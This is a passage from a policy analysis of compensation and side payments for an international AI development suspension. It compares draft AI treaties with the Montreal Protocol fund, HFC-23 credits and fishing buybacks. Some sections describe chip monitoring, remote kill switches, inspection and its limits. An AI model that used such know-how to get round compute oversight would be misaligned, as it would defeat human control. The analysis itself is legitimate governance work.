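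The draft includes some payments to chip owners, mainly to help find the chips. Governments could buy the chips, or subsidize the electricity of owners who move them into monitored buildings. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. Scher and colleagues expect these payments to be most useful for clusters equivalent to roughly 16 to 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are too small to spot from a satellite. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

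Owners of large data centers would keep their chips and could still run older models under supervision. The draft's notes suggest that the US government could also seize chips and pay for them under the Takings Clause. None of these measures would compensate a company for being unable to train new models.

Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. None of its fifteen articles provides for paying chip owners or guarantees poorer members a share of AI's benefits. It comes closer to a real suspension in one respect, because owners must switch off a group of chips if inspectors can't tell whether it is doing something forbidden. The article containing this rule doesn't specify who covers the loss.

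In both drafts, access depends mostly on membership, since only members may own or run large numbers of AI chips. A country that refuses to join gives them up. The drafts differ over who pays for the inspectors. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, every member contributes on a scale based on the one used by the United Nations. Scher and colleagues charge only the members of the governing council, at first the United States and China. Everyone else would get the inspections free, which amounts to a side payment in kind.

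MIRI also proposes compensating former AI developers with funded jobs in safer research, partly to make it more expensive for other countries to hire them.

The penalties for states are worked out in much more detail than the payments. They start with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, and escalate, as a last resort, to sabotage and military strikes on data centers. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

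In the worked example, A could get B to join without paying it anything by threatening sanctions that would cost B more than 20. The threat costs A nothing unless A has to carry it out, which would be expensive. But joining under threat leaves B 20 worse off than before the talks, so B will leave as soon as the threat weakens, whereas it would willingly stay if it had received 30. Scher and colleagues themselves note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program. Sanctions are easier to justify when the target would gain by staying out than when it would lose heavily by joining.

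Scher and colleagues' most useful idea for the United States and China may be one they left out of their draft text. The two countries could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Alternatively, every new chip could need regular approval to keep working from several countries, which could withhold it from a country that broke the deal. Such approvals would tie each side's systems to the other's conduct faster than any court could. But chips secure enough to resist tampering by a government could take two to five years to develop, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

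The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, relies mainly on permission. Companies would need to pass audits to build models above a certain size, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause any project whose risks were unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues treat incentives as a separate process that a treaty needs alongside its rules. The size limit would largely decide how many companies lose money. The proposals reviewed in the paper set limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Compensating every company above the lowest limit would cost far more than compensating the few above the highest.

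Finke looks at how such an agreement should end. He assumes that it would include neither payments nor strong sanctions, and that countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing them. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data center has taken so far.

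The notice period would affect how much A should pay and when. If B can leave after four months, A takes a risk by paying for ten months in advance. B can also give notice just to demand a higher price, especially if A has become more afraid of the systems since the deal began.

Finke worries that companies will try to meet the conditions for ending the limits whether or not AI has become safe, and that others may try to keep the limits after they have served their purpose. A generous side payment would put B in the second group. If A pays 30, B gains 10 from the suspension, so it has a reason to keep finding new dangers for as long as the payments continue. If A pays just above 20, B gains almost nothing from the suspension and has little reason to prolong it.

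## How did the Montreal Protocol pay countries to give up ozone-depleting chemicals?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Since 1991, richer members have helped poorer ones pay for the switch to other chemicals through the Multilateral Fund. The fund is a side payment between states, because two of the world's largest countries refused to join the treaty until they were offered money.

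### Why China and India held out

The original treaty required industrialized countries to halve their CFC use by about 2000 and gave developing countries ten more years, but China and India did not join. They had done little to cause the problem, the substitutes cost more, and Western chemical companies owned much of the technology for making them. At a conference in London in 1989, both countries asked for a fund to help them switch and indicated they would find it difficult to sign without one, according to a news report republished by Sikh Heritage Education.

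China and India had bargaining power because of the ozone-depleting chemicals they might produce later. When the treaty's members met in London in June 1990, they already accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But China and India had 37% of the world's population, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990), and most of their households did not yet own a refrigerator. If both countries had built large CFC industries, they could have offset much of the other countries' cuts.

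According to Dialogue Earth, the bargain reached at the 1990 meeting was that industrialized countries would eliminate CFCs completely and sooner, developing countries would do the same ten years later, and industrialized countries would pay into a fund to help with the cost.

India also wanted the technology, and its environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, clashed with the United States and others over it for several days. The final text required members to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair and favorable terms. This was weaker than a guarantee, since companies owned the patents, not the governments making the promise. One country that had not yet joined complained that it still had no assurance on technology and that the fund covered only 1991 to 1993.

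The compliance rules give developing countries firmer protection if the help they receive is inadequate. The amended treaty acknowledges that their ability to meet the limits will depend on the money and technology they receive. A developing country that has done everything practicable and still can't comply because the help was inadequate can notify the other members. They then can't start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the case. So if the donors stop paying, they lose some of their ability to enforce the limits. The two states in the earlier example needed a mutual condition of this kind.

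China and India announced at the London meeting that they would recommend joining the protocol. A year later China confirmed that it would join, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. By then 17 countries had joined since the London meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

Donors had tied the size of the fund to which countries joined. It started at $160 million for three years and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries became members. Margaret Thatcher, then Britain's prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers of the chemicals joined. In June 1991, at the meeting that welcomed China's announcement, the members raised the total to $200 million. Tying the money to membership meant that donors would not have to pay the full amount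 if the most important non-members refused to join.

### Who pays, who receives and who decides

A developing country qualifies for money if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person per year. Singapore counted as a developing country but used too much to qualify, and had to contribute $69,041 a year. One delegate in London complained that his country's consumption left it awkwardly between the countries that received money and those that contributed. Today 147 countries qualify.

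The donors divided the bill using the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, which mostly follows national income and therefore charges the countries most able to pay. Some donors had wanted each country to pay according to how much of the chemicals it had used in 1986, which would have charged those who created the danger.

No country had to pay more than 25%, a ceiling that affected only the United States. The other donors divided the remaining 75% in proportion to their UN shares. Japan's UN share was 11.38%, out of about 63.7% for all donors except the United States, so it paid 11.38 ÷ 63.7 × 75%, or 13.4%. That was about $7.1 million a year, compared with $13.3 million from the United States. Britain's contribution was 5.7%, which over three years explains the $9 million that Thatcher had promised.

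An Executive Committee of fourteen countries decides how to spend the money. Donors choose seven members and recipients choose the other seven, and the chair alternates between the two groups each year. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. With all fourteen voting, that means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group. Donors therefore can't impose conditions, and recipients can't award themselves money, if most of the other group's members object.

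Treaty members have a similar voting rule for decisions about the fund as a whole, but they have avoided using it. In July 2026, an official warned that a contest for a seat on a different committee might lead to the treaty's first vote, according to the Ozone Secretariat's record of the meeting.

The committee relies on other agencies to carry out projects. In 1990 it asked the World Bank to manage the investments, the UN Development Programme to help with feasibility studies, and the UN Environment Programme to collect and share information. One large prospective donor had insisted on using existing agencies to avoid a new bureaucracy. It also insisted that the fund should not become a precedent, and the treaty says that the fund leaves open the arrangements for other environmental problems. Governments that are asked to pay for an AI suspension would probably want a similar clause.

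### How a factory's claim works

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra costs of complying with the treaty. A factory that was going to replace a worn-out machine anyway can't charge the whole replacement to the fund. The list that members adopted in 1990 includes:

- converting factories that make the chemicals or use them in other products
- closing equipment early, or leaving it idle because of the treaty
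- building new capacity to replace what a country gives up
- patents, royalties, retraining and research
- higher running costs, for a limited transition period

A claim must be based on the most cost-effective option and can't count the same cost twice. The committee also considers what the factory will save. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*, which members adopted in 1992, kept the requirement to consider whether old plants could be used for something else, so that a country loses less of its investment.

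Suppose a refrigerator factory in a developing country has three identical production lines that use CFCs. (This example is invented, and the real rules on deductions are more detailed.) New equipment and training cost $500,000 a line. The substitute chemicals cost an extra $75,000 a line each year, but the new machines save $25,000 in electricity, so running costs rise by $50,000 a year. If the fund covers this increase for two years, each line costs $600,000 to convert, and the whole factory costs $1.8 million.

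| Step | Deduction | Amount left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of converting all three lines | | $1,800,000 |
| One line was built after the cut-off date | $600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| A company from a rich country owns 25% | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| 20% of output goes to rich countries | $180,000 | $720,000 |

The first deduction protects against moral hazard. If the fund paid for every line, an owner could install a cheap CFC line this year and get money to replace it next year. The 1990 list mentioned cut-off dates for early closures and idle equipment but left the committee to choose them. A date in the past works best because a future date gives owners time to build new lines before it arrives.

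The deduction for foreign ownership keeps donors from subsidizing companies in their own countries that could pay for the conversion themselves. The export deduction has a similar purpose, because customers in rich countries were going to stop accepting refrigerators made with CFCs, and the factory would have had to convert that part of its production anyway. The export deduction also reduces how much the subsidy helps a factory that competes with manufacturers in the donor countries.

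To claim from the fund, the owner needs the government to include the factory in its national plan. An agency such as the World Bank prepares the proposal with the owner, and the committee's staff examine the figures. Under the 1990 rules, this claim would go to the committee itself because it exceeds $500,000. A country could ask the committee to review a decision on a smaller claim. Once the committee approves, the agency pays for the work and checks that the factory has taken the old equipment out of use.

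The owner in this example gets $720,000, or 40% of the real cost of $1.8 million. A factory with only local owners, no exports and no new lines could get the full amount. Neither would get anything for profits lost during the conversion unless the committee agreed to count those losses as a cost of idleness.

### Paying to close production

Converting refrigerator factories reduces demand for CFCs, but CFC producers can still look for other buyers. Paying plants to close one at a time lets the remaining plants increase production to serve the same customers. In the late 1990s the fund therefore began making agreements with whole countries. China, the largest producer in the developing world, agreed to close all its CFC plants in stages, and India made a similar agreement.

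Such an agreement sets a total payment and a declining limit on national production. The fund pays in yearly installments and releases each one after checking that the country stayed within its limit. If the country exceeds the limit, the fund can hold back or reduce the money. The government decides which plants close first and how to compensate their owners, so the committee doesn't have to study every plant's accounts.

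The penalty must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable even when inspectors miss some of it. Suppose a producer makes $500 in profit on each tonne above the limit, and the fund deducts $1,000 for each excess tonne that inspectors find. This deters cheating if they find every tonne, but if they find only a third, the expected penalty is about $333 a tonne, less than the profit. The fund would then have to deduct more than $1,500 for each tonne found, or improve its inspections.

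The fund also loses its power to withhold money under an agreement once the country has received its last installment. China closed its declared CFC plants ahead of schedule, but air measurements later showed that emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, had begun rising again, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The producers appear to have been operating illegally, and emissions fell after the authorities acted. Donors kept some influence during this period because the fund was still paying China to give up other chemicals.

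### What the fund has cost

By the late 1990s the fund had allocated $570 million to projects in over 100 countries, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*. China was the largest recipient. Governments had provided the fund with over $3 billion by 2014.

The members agree on a new budget every three years. Earlier ones averaged about $500 million, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023). The budget for 2024–2026 was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). If the three budgets before that were about average, the total up to 2026 is roughly $5.5 billion. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some money carries over from one budget to the next and is counted twice.

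The recent increase is due to the Kigali Amendment, which members adopted in 2016 and which covers hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. HFCs replaced the older chemicals in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Developing countries are therefore receiving money to replace some of the substitutes that the fund had helped them adopt.

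In November 2026, the members met in Kigali to set the budget for 2027–2029. Their expert panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. On November 7, the members agreed on $695 million, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Of that, $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from before. The total is 57% of the panel's lowest estimate, and the new money alone is 29%.

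The unspent money helps explain the cut. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, the United States repeatedly argued in 2025 that the last budget was too high and that the committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. The group's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) instead called the underspending a missed opportunity and urged the committee to approve more projects.

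The fund's recent pace somewhat supports the lower figure. In July 2026 the committee approved projects worth $111.3 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). The committee normally meets twice a year, so at that rate it would approve $668 million in three years, close to the new budget. But that is only one meeting, and slow approvals don't show that countries need less money. Countries may need help preparing claims, or the rules may be too strict. If the panel is right about the need, some countries will have to pay more themselves or miss their limits.

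### Did the money make countries comply?

The fund clearly helped bring countries into the treaty. China and India asked for money and said they would join after it was promised. *The road ahead* called the fund pivotal in getting developing countries to ratify. Its effect on what countries did after joining is harder to measure. Almost every country joined, and every developing country below the consumption limit could ask for money, so there is no good comparison group that had to comply without it.

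The treaty also put pressure on countries by restricting trade in the chemicals with those that stayed outside it. According to an archived government note from the Global Atmosphere Division, members that failed to ratify the 1990 changes or supply data by a 1993 deadline would count as outsiders for the newly added chemicals and face a ban on trading them. A country could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the rules anyway, so the ban served to stop outsiders from profiting from other countries' restraint.

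The threat of losing its suppliers could be enough to make a small country that imported all its CFCs join the treaty. China and India were in a stronger position because they could make their own CFCs and had enormous home markets. They held out for a fund even though the 1987 treaty already included trade restrictions. This is fairly good evidence that the threat of restrictions alone would not have brought them in by 1990, although it would have become more serious as other countries joined.

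The other pressure to switch came from substitutes. Once industrialized countries had set a date for eliminating CFCs, their companies had to develop alternatives, and several governments reported in 1990 that they were already well ahead of schedule. As alternatives became cheaper and manufacturers stopped designing equipment for the old chemicals, factories in developing countries had their own reasons to switch. The fund probably paid for some conversions that would otherwise have happened later. Its rules are meant to limit this by deducting savings and exports from its grants, but officials can't observe what a factory would have done without the money.

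By late 2025, developing countries were ahead of schedule in reducing HCFCs, which replaced CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer, according to a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency. This could mean that the payments worked well or that the limits were easy to meet. In the same briefing, the agency expresses concern that HCFC production in these countries has exceeded consumption every year since 2014.

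Almost all members have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first national plans of 91 countries, an average of about $1.9 million each. Such small sums probably don't explain most of the result, especially since the first limit for most developing countries only froze their consumption. The money may have been more useful for setting up licensing systems and training officials, without which a country can't enforce a limit.

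The strongest argument for the fund is that its payments persuaded two countries to join the protocol when the trade restrictions had not. Substitutes then made it much cheaper for those countries to keep their promises. Without the substitutes, the fund would have needed far more money.

### When destroying a gas paid better than selling the product

HFC-23 is a gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. It traps more than 10,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A factory can collect it and burn it in a special incinerator, which costs money but is not difficult.

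HCFC-22 factories, mostly in China and India, began earning credits by destroying their HFC-23. The credits came under the Kyoto Protocol, a separate climate treaty, and not from the Multilateral Fund. Companies in rich countries could meet part of their Kyoto targets by buying credits from projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas.

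Some invented figures show why this was so profitable. A factory makes 4,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and sells it for $1,500 a tonne, earning $6 million. It also produces 100 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste, which it can destroy for $500,000. At 10,000 credits a tonne, it gets a million credits for doing so and sells them at $10 each, earning $10 million, which is more than it earns from its product. An incremental-cost payment would have covered only the $500,000 cost of destroying the waste.

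The price of a credit reflected what it would cost a buyer to reduce emissions elsewhere, not the cost of an incinerator. Buyers may still have saved money compared with cutting their own emissions. But the factories had a reason to produce more HCFC-22, or to run their equipment in a way that created more HFC-23, just to have more HFC-23 to destroy.

The scheme's designers had foreseen some of this and limited credits to older factories and to amounts based on past production, which worked much like a cut-off date. That kept investors from building new factories for the credits, but existing ones could still gain by producing up to their limit. Some plants generated more HFC-23 when they could earn credits for it than when they couldn't. The European Union, the largest buyer, eventually banned these credits from its carbon market.

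When the credits ended, factories lost the income they had earned by running their incinerators. The Kigali Amendment now requires members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, but atmospheric measurements show much higher emissions than countries report. In November 2026 the members responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and asking scientists for more analysis. They failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, although the fund's committee had decided in July to pay for some pilot projects.

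A payment scheme for AI could make the same mistake if it paid owners according to the value of the danger they removed. Suppose a government paid $1 million for each dangerous model a company switched off, and the company could train another for $200,000. It would then have a reason to keep training dangerous models. Paying only the cost of switching a model off would remove most of that incentive, though the company would have a reason to exaggerate the cost.

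### What carries over to AI

The fund's accounting suits customers who can move to another service. If the translation agency can switch to an older model, its loss is a small extra cost that an official could check. A refrigerator factory can still make refrigerators without CFCs, but a business that loses an AI model it can't replace may have nothing to sell, and the fund would have no conversion to pay for.

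This difference also affects how much money a fund would need. The Multilateral Fund's first three-year budget of $160 million was less than one day of Anthropic's sales last summer, and its record budget of $965 million would cover about five days. Sales are only a rough guide to losses, but the comparison suggests that a fund of this size could help public services or small firms through a suspension but would be far too small to compensate the large providers.

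The cut-off date would carry over to AI, but it would be harder to choose because AI companies buy chips much faster than refrigerator makers bought production lines. If a country doubled its stock of chips in the year after the date, half of them would not qualify for payment, and the country might decide that the offer was too small. A later date would include more chips but give owners more time to buy them just to get the payment. The deduction for foreign ownership would cause a similar problem, because many countries host data centers that belong to American companies.

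The division into donors and recipients fits AI less well. In 1990 the countries that used the most CFCs were rich enough to pay, and they paid countries that used little. A similar fund could work between the leading AI countries and those that want to join an agreement but can't afford inspectors or substitute services. It would do less for the United States and China. They might still find it useful to have a committee that represents both sides equally and lets each block the other, particularly if neither trusts an outside body with the money.

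Inspectors would also find it harder to detect illegal use of an AI model than illegal production of a gas. CFC-11 from an illegal plant mixes into the air, where scientists in other countries can measure it without the producer's permission. An AI model running in a data center leaves no such trace. Its electricity use may be visible, but the same chips could be running a permitted model.

The item on the 1990 list most like the cost of a suspension is the cost of equipment left idle because of the treaty. A data center owner could reasonably claim compensation under a similar rule. But the fund expected idle equipment to be converted or scrapped, after which payments would stop, whereas a suspended data center has to remain ready to restart. If the suspension had no fixed end, donors would have to keep paying without knowing the total in advance.

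## Did paying fishing boats to leave reduce fishing?

The Multilateral Fund mostly paid factories to change what they made. Where fishing fleets were too large, governments have instead paid owners to take boats out of fishing. The payments remove boats, but fishing falls only if something also stops the remaining boats from catching more. In 2003 a buyback on the US West Coast retired about a third of a trawler fleet, and many of the boats that stayed then caught more on each trip.

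### Too many boats

Suppose regulators let a fleet catch $12 million of fish a year, and a boat costs $100,000 a year to run. With 60 boats, each catches $200,000 of fish and makes a $100,000 profit. That profit attracts more boats until there are 120, each catching just enough to cover its costs. The fleet now spends twice as much to catch the same fish. Owners who are only breaking even also have a strong reason to exceed the limit or lobby for a higher one. Nobody wants to leave first, because the remaining owners would share the fish they gave up.

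A government can pay a fishing boat's owner for the boat, the fishing permit or both. An owner who sells only the boat can use the permit with another boat, and one who sells only the permit can move the boat to another fishery. Buying both prevents this but costs more. Governments have also bought fishing gear, though less often, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

### The auction of 2003

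West Coast groundfish trawlers drag nets for sole, rockfish, sablefish and other species off California, Oregon and Washington. The fleet tripled between 1976 and 1979, after the United States excluded foreign boats. Catches of important species later collapsed, and in 2000 the federal government declared the fishery a disaster.

Congress authorized a buyback of up to $46 million. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), also known as NOAA Fisheries, ran it as a reverse auction, in which each owner named a price for leaving. The rules are in NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Act Provisions; Fishing Capacity Reduction Program; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery* (2003). The agency gave each bid a score:

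score = price asked ÷ the boat's average yearly catch value

The agency divided each bid by the boat's average annual catch value in its three best years between 1998 and 2001. It accepted the lowest scores first, until the next bid would have exceeded the budget. For example, a busy trawler that caught $400,000 of fish a year would score 1.5 if its owner bid $600,000, while a boat that caught $20,000 a year would score 5 if its owner bid $100,000. The agency would buy the trawler first, although it cost six times as much, because that removed more fishing per dollar. Owners couldn't improve their scores by fishing harder, because the years that counted had already passed.

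NMFS accepted 91 of 108 bids. It paid $45,662,471, or about $500,000 a boat, and retired 239 permits, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*. The 91 boats had earned 40% of the trawl fleet's revenue in 2002, so they weren't all idle.

These boats may never fish again anywhere, and their owners can't register them in another country. Most owners could keep their boats for other uses. NMFS said this removed more fishing capacity for the money than scrapping every boat would have. But the owners could return to fishing in a different boat. One commenter asked NMFS to forbid this, and the agency replied that it had no legal authority to.

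### What happened to the boats that stayed

Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico (2026), in *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?*, compared ports that lost many boats to the buyback with ports that lost few. The departing boats had earned 61% of groundfish revenue in Eureka, California, and 15% in San Francisco. The researchers followed 70 trawlers that fished for groundfish every year from 1994 to 2010. These boats' total revenue rose by 1.4% for each percentage point of local groundfish revenue that the buyback removed. Compounded over the average removal of 27.7%, that is a 47% increase in annual revenue.

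The 70 trawlers made no more trips than before, but they brought back more fish from each one, including more of the cheaper species. The study found no clear gain when it included trawlers that fished only in some years, so the benefit went to trawlers that were already active. Revenue had been slipping before 2003 in the ports that later lost the most boats. If that decline would have continued anyway, the true gain is larger than the estimate.

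These figures show that fishing fell by less than the drop in the number of boats would suggest, but they don't show how much the total catch changed. At the average removal, the active trawlers' groundfish revenue was nearly double what the study estimates it would have been without the buyback. The fishery recovered, and the Marine Stewardship Council certified it as sustainable in 2014, but regulators had also changed the catch rules in the meantime.

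The 70 trawlers gained about $23.9 million over seven years, after fees and extra running costs. Before fees, they gained $4.66 for every dollar of fees they paid, but this overstates their return because fees started late and were too low to repay the program's loan on time. When Strabo and colleagues instead used the payments needed to repay the loan in 30 years, the figure fell to $1.52. The gains varied widely by port. On average, a trawler in one of the hardest-hit ports gained about $596,000, while one in a port that lost less than 10% of its fishing ended up about $10,000 worse off.

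### Making the remaining boats pay

Taxpayers covered $10 million of the cost. The government lent the other $35.7 million, and fishermen who stayed had to repay it over 30 years through a fee of up to 5% on the value of their catch. Groundfish trawl fishermen owed $28.4 million of the loan. Crab and shrimp fishermen owed the rest, because many of the retired boats had also fished for crab and shrimp.

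The industry voted on the loan after the auction, when everyone could see how many boats would leave and at what price. More than 85% approved it. But NMFS sent a ballot for every permit, and the bidders still held theirs, so some of the approving votes probably came from owners who expected to take the money and never pay the fee.

Charging the remaining boats for the buyout is sensible, since they get the fish, but it was done poorly because NMFS didn't start collecting fees until September 2005. *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (Holland, Steiner and Warlick, 2017) reports that about $4.2 million in interest had built up on the trawlers' share of the loan by then. With the interest rate at 6.97%, the fees collected from 2006 to 2010 covered little more than interest, and the trawlers still owed over $32.5 million in 2011.

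The fishermen who stayed had paid $39.6 million by June 2020, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Funds applied to reduce Pacific Coast groundfish buyback loan*. That was $11 million more than they had borrowed, and they were still in debt. A 2014 law to refinance the loan had never taken effect. In August 2020 the government wrote off $5.9 million, roughly what the late start to repayment had cost them. The balance was $9.8 million at the start of 2023, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program Sub-loan Balances* (2023). The fee has been 2.25% since January 2025.

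The fee was also charged to the wrong people. In 2011 regulators divided the permitted catch into tradable shares, known as individual quotas, and gave the retired boats' share to the owners who had stayed. Holland and colleagues used market prices to estimate what this extra quota was worth each year from 2011 to 2014.

| | Value of the extra quota per year | Fees paid per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
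| Pacific whiting | $0.57 million | $1.87 million |
| Other groundfish | $3.51 million | $1.44 million |
| Total | $4.08 million | $3.31 million |

The retired boats had accounted for less than 6% of the whiting catch, but whiting boats paid more than half of the fees and so subsidized the other boats. A quota owner could also lease out the extra quota and pay nothing, because the boat that caught the fish owed the fee. Holland and colleagues suggest charging quota owners instead.

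Whether the industry as a whole gained depends on which costs are counted. The extra quota earned $5.25 million a year after subtracting running costs such as fuel and wages, but only $2.37 million after also subtracting the fixed costs of keeping a boat. The lower figure is less than the fees. Holland and colleagues think the true gain is between the two figures and probably exceeded the cost of the loan.

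### Buying boats that weren't fishing

If a government offers every owner the same price, those with the least to lose accept first. *Fisheries Buybacks*, edited by Curtis and Squires (2007), says low offers attract only the less productive boats. The book suggests holding several rounds or letting owners bid, as the National Marine Fisheries Service did on the West Coast.

In 2002 the government ran a cheaper program in New England, buying only permits. Of the 502 owners who offered to sell, it accepted bids from 245, totaling $9.6 million, or about $39,000 each, according to NOAA Fisheries (2002). The bids it turned down averaged about $349,000. The permits it bought would have allowed some 21,500 days of fishing, so it paid about $450 per day.

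This was much cheaper than $500,000 a boat, but much of the money may have bought fishing rights that owners weren't using. An owner who fishes hard for a living is unlikely to sell the right to do so for $39,000. Buying idle permits isn't necessarily a waste, because owners can start using them again once fish recover, but it shouldn't count as a reduction in fishing today.

The West Coast program had the same weakness in the crab and shrimp fisheries. One commenter told NMFS that at least 100 of Oregon's crab permits were idle, so other boats could use them to replace the retired boats without anyone issuing a new permit. Oregon's shrimp rules were worse, because the state had to hold a lottery to bring the number of active permits back up if it fell below 150. There were 186 at the time, so a large enough buyback would have led the state to replace some of the permits that fishermen were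 paying to retire.

### Bigger engines and better nets

A successful buyback makes fishing more profitable, which gives the remaining owners a reason to invest in stronger engines, better electronics or larger nets. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* calls this investment "capital stuffing" and warns that it can cancel out the benefit of removing boats. According to Holland and colleagues, studies of past buybacks have generally confirmed that new investment reduces the gains.

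This doesn't seem to have happened on the West Coast, where the gains lasted until at least 2010. Strabo and colleagues think they lasted because regulators announced alongside the buyback that future quotas would depend only on catches up to 2003. An owner who bought a bigger engine in 2004 couldn't use it to win a larger quota.

Holland, Gudmundsson and Gates (1999), in *Do fishing vessel buyback programs work*, were among those who stressed that removing boats isn't enough if the remaining owners still have a reason to reinvest. Regulators can close the fishery to new boats or restrict the size of existing ones, but owners can get around a size limit. Individual quotas work better because they limit how much each owner may catch, even with a bigger engine. Quotas also let owners pay each other to leave. The number of active West Coast boats catching groundfish other than whiting fell from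 119 in 2009 to 83 in 2014 without another buyback.

A buyback is therefore more useful as a step towards quotas than on its own. Squires argued in a 2010 review that the West Coast buyback restored profits, which gave fishermen "breathing room" to agree on further changes. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, the government offered a buyback only if the industry agreed to move to quotas. A 1997 buyback in Australia's southeast trawl fishery, which already had quotas, led to lasting efficiency gains.

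### Building boats to sell to the government

Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2005) extended the criticism in *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* by asking what happens when boat owners expect a buyback.

A boat costs $1 million. Over the boats' lifetime, the fishery will bring in $60 million after running costs, however many boats share it. Owners keep building until a boat's share just covers its price, which happens at 60 boats. The government then unexpectedly buys 40 boats for $500,000 each, spending $20 million and leaving 20 boats.

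Now suppose the owners expect the offer before they build. Together they will receive $60 million from fishing and $20 million from the government, so they build 80 boats. The same buyback leaves 40 boats instead of 20. The 20 extra boats cost $20 million, the same amount the government paid, and the owners are no richer on average. In the years before the buyback, 80 boats also fish instead of 60.

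A government can avoid this by never paying, or by paying only once and without warning. But owners may not believe a promise not to pay again, because they can predict that fishing towns will be in distress in the next crisis and another buyback will look like the kindest option. Economists call this a time consistency problem. Clark, Munro and colleagues found in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* (2007) that even individual quotas can't be relied on to remove it completely, because owners may still overbuild in the years before the quotas start.

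Kaplow described this overbuilding problem for investors in general, but the evidence for it in fishing is limited. Researchers have often seen owners reinvest after a buyback, but the claim that owners build boats in order to sell them later seems to rest mostly on models like this one. In the West Coast data, the boats that were about to leave earned a different share of their ports' revenue in 2003, the year of the auction, which may reflect strategic behavior. That is a good reason to base payments on earlier years, though it doesn't prove that anyone built a boat for the money.

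### Buying chips instead of boats

A government that offered the same price for every AI chip would mostly get old ones, the problem state A faced when buying chips from state B. It could instead copy the West Coast formula and rank bids by the price asked per unit of computing the chip had recently done. But NMFS had official sales records of each boat's catch and refused to accept higher figures from the owners. Governments have no comparable record of each chip's use, so they would have to build one or trust the seller.

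Idle chips could undermine a buyout faster than idle boats, because an owner may need weeks to get an unused trawler ready but can move work onto a spare chip within hours. If a government paid to take only busy chips out of use, the same models might be running on spare ones the next day.

Work would also shift to the remaining chips. Limiting new chips would not be enough, because owners could run their existing ones around the clock or write more efficient software. The West Coast solved this problem by limiting the catch, and the equivalent for AI is to limit total computing or ban particular uses of it on every chip. Even then, a partial reduction may not help much. Fish stocks benefit if boats catch a third less, but a model that breaks into computer networks could be almost as dangerous with a third fewer chips. Chip buybacks therefore make more sense for slowing AI development in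 general than for stopping one dangerous model.

Charging the remaining firms could work if only some firms had to stop. If Alder closed and its customers moved to Birch and other rivals, those rivals could repay a loan used to compensate Alder's customers. At the West Coast interest rate, a $1 billion loan over five years would cost about $244 million a year, or 1.2% of the rivals' sales if those totaled $20 billion a year. The whiting boats' experience suggests charging each rival according to the business it gained, not its total sales. If every firm had to stop, there would be no sales to charge, so the fee would have to wait until services restarted, with interest building up as it did in 2004 and 2005.

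For an AI provider, the equivalent of building extra boats is getting more customers to depend on its model. Suppose a provider expects a 10% chance of a halt and a government payment of $2 million for each hospital contract that the halt interrupts. Each contract is then worth an extra $200,000 on average, so the provider would gain by signing up a hospital even at a loss of $100,000. It might also encourage the hospital to drop its manual procedures, since officials would then find it harder to refuse payment. Limiting compensation to contracts signed before a past cut-off date would remove most of this incentive, but only if providers believed that the government would stick to that date.

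AI companies have had little reason to behave this way so far, because the government announced no payment to Anthropic after the June order. The first generous payout would give them a reason. If the government then promised never to pay again, companies would find that harder to believe than fishermen would, because hospitals and government offices might by then depend on the model.

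## What were owners paid when coal and nuclear plants were closed?

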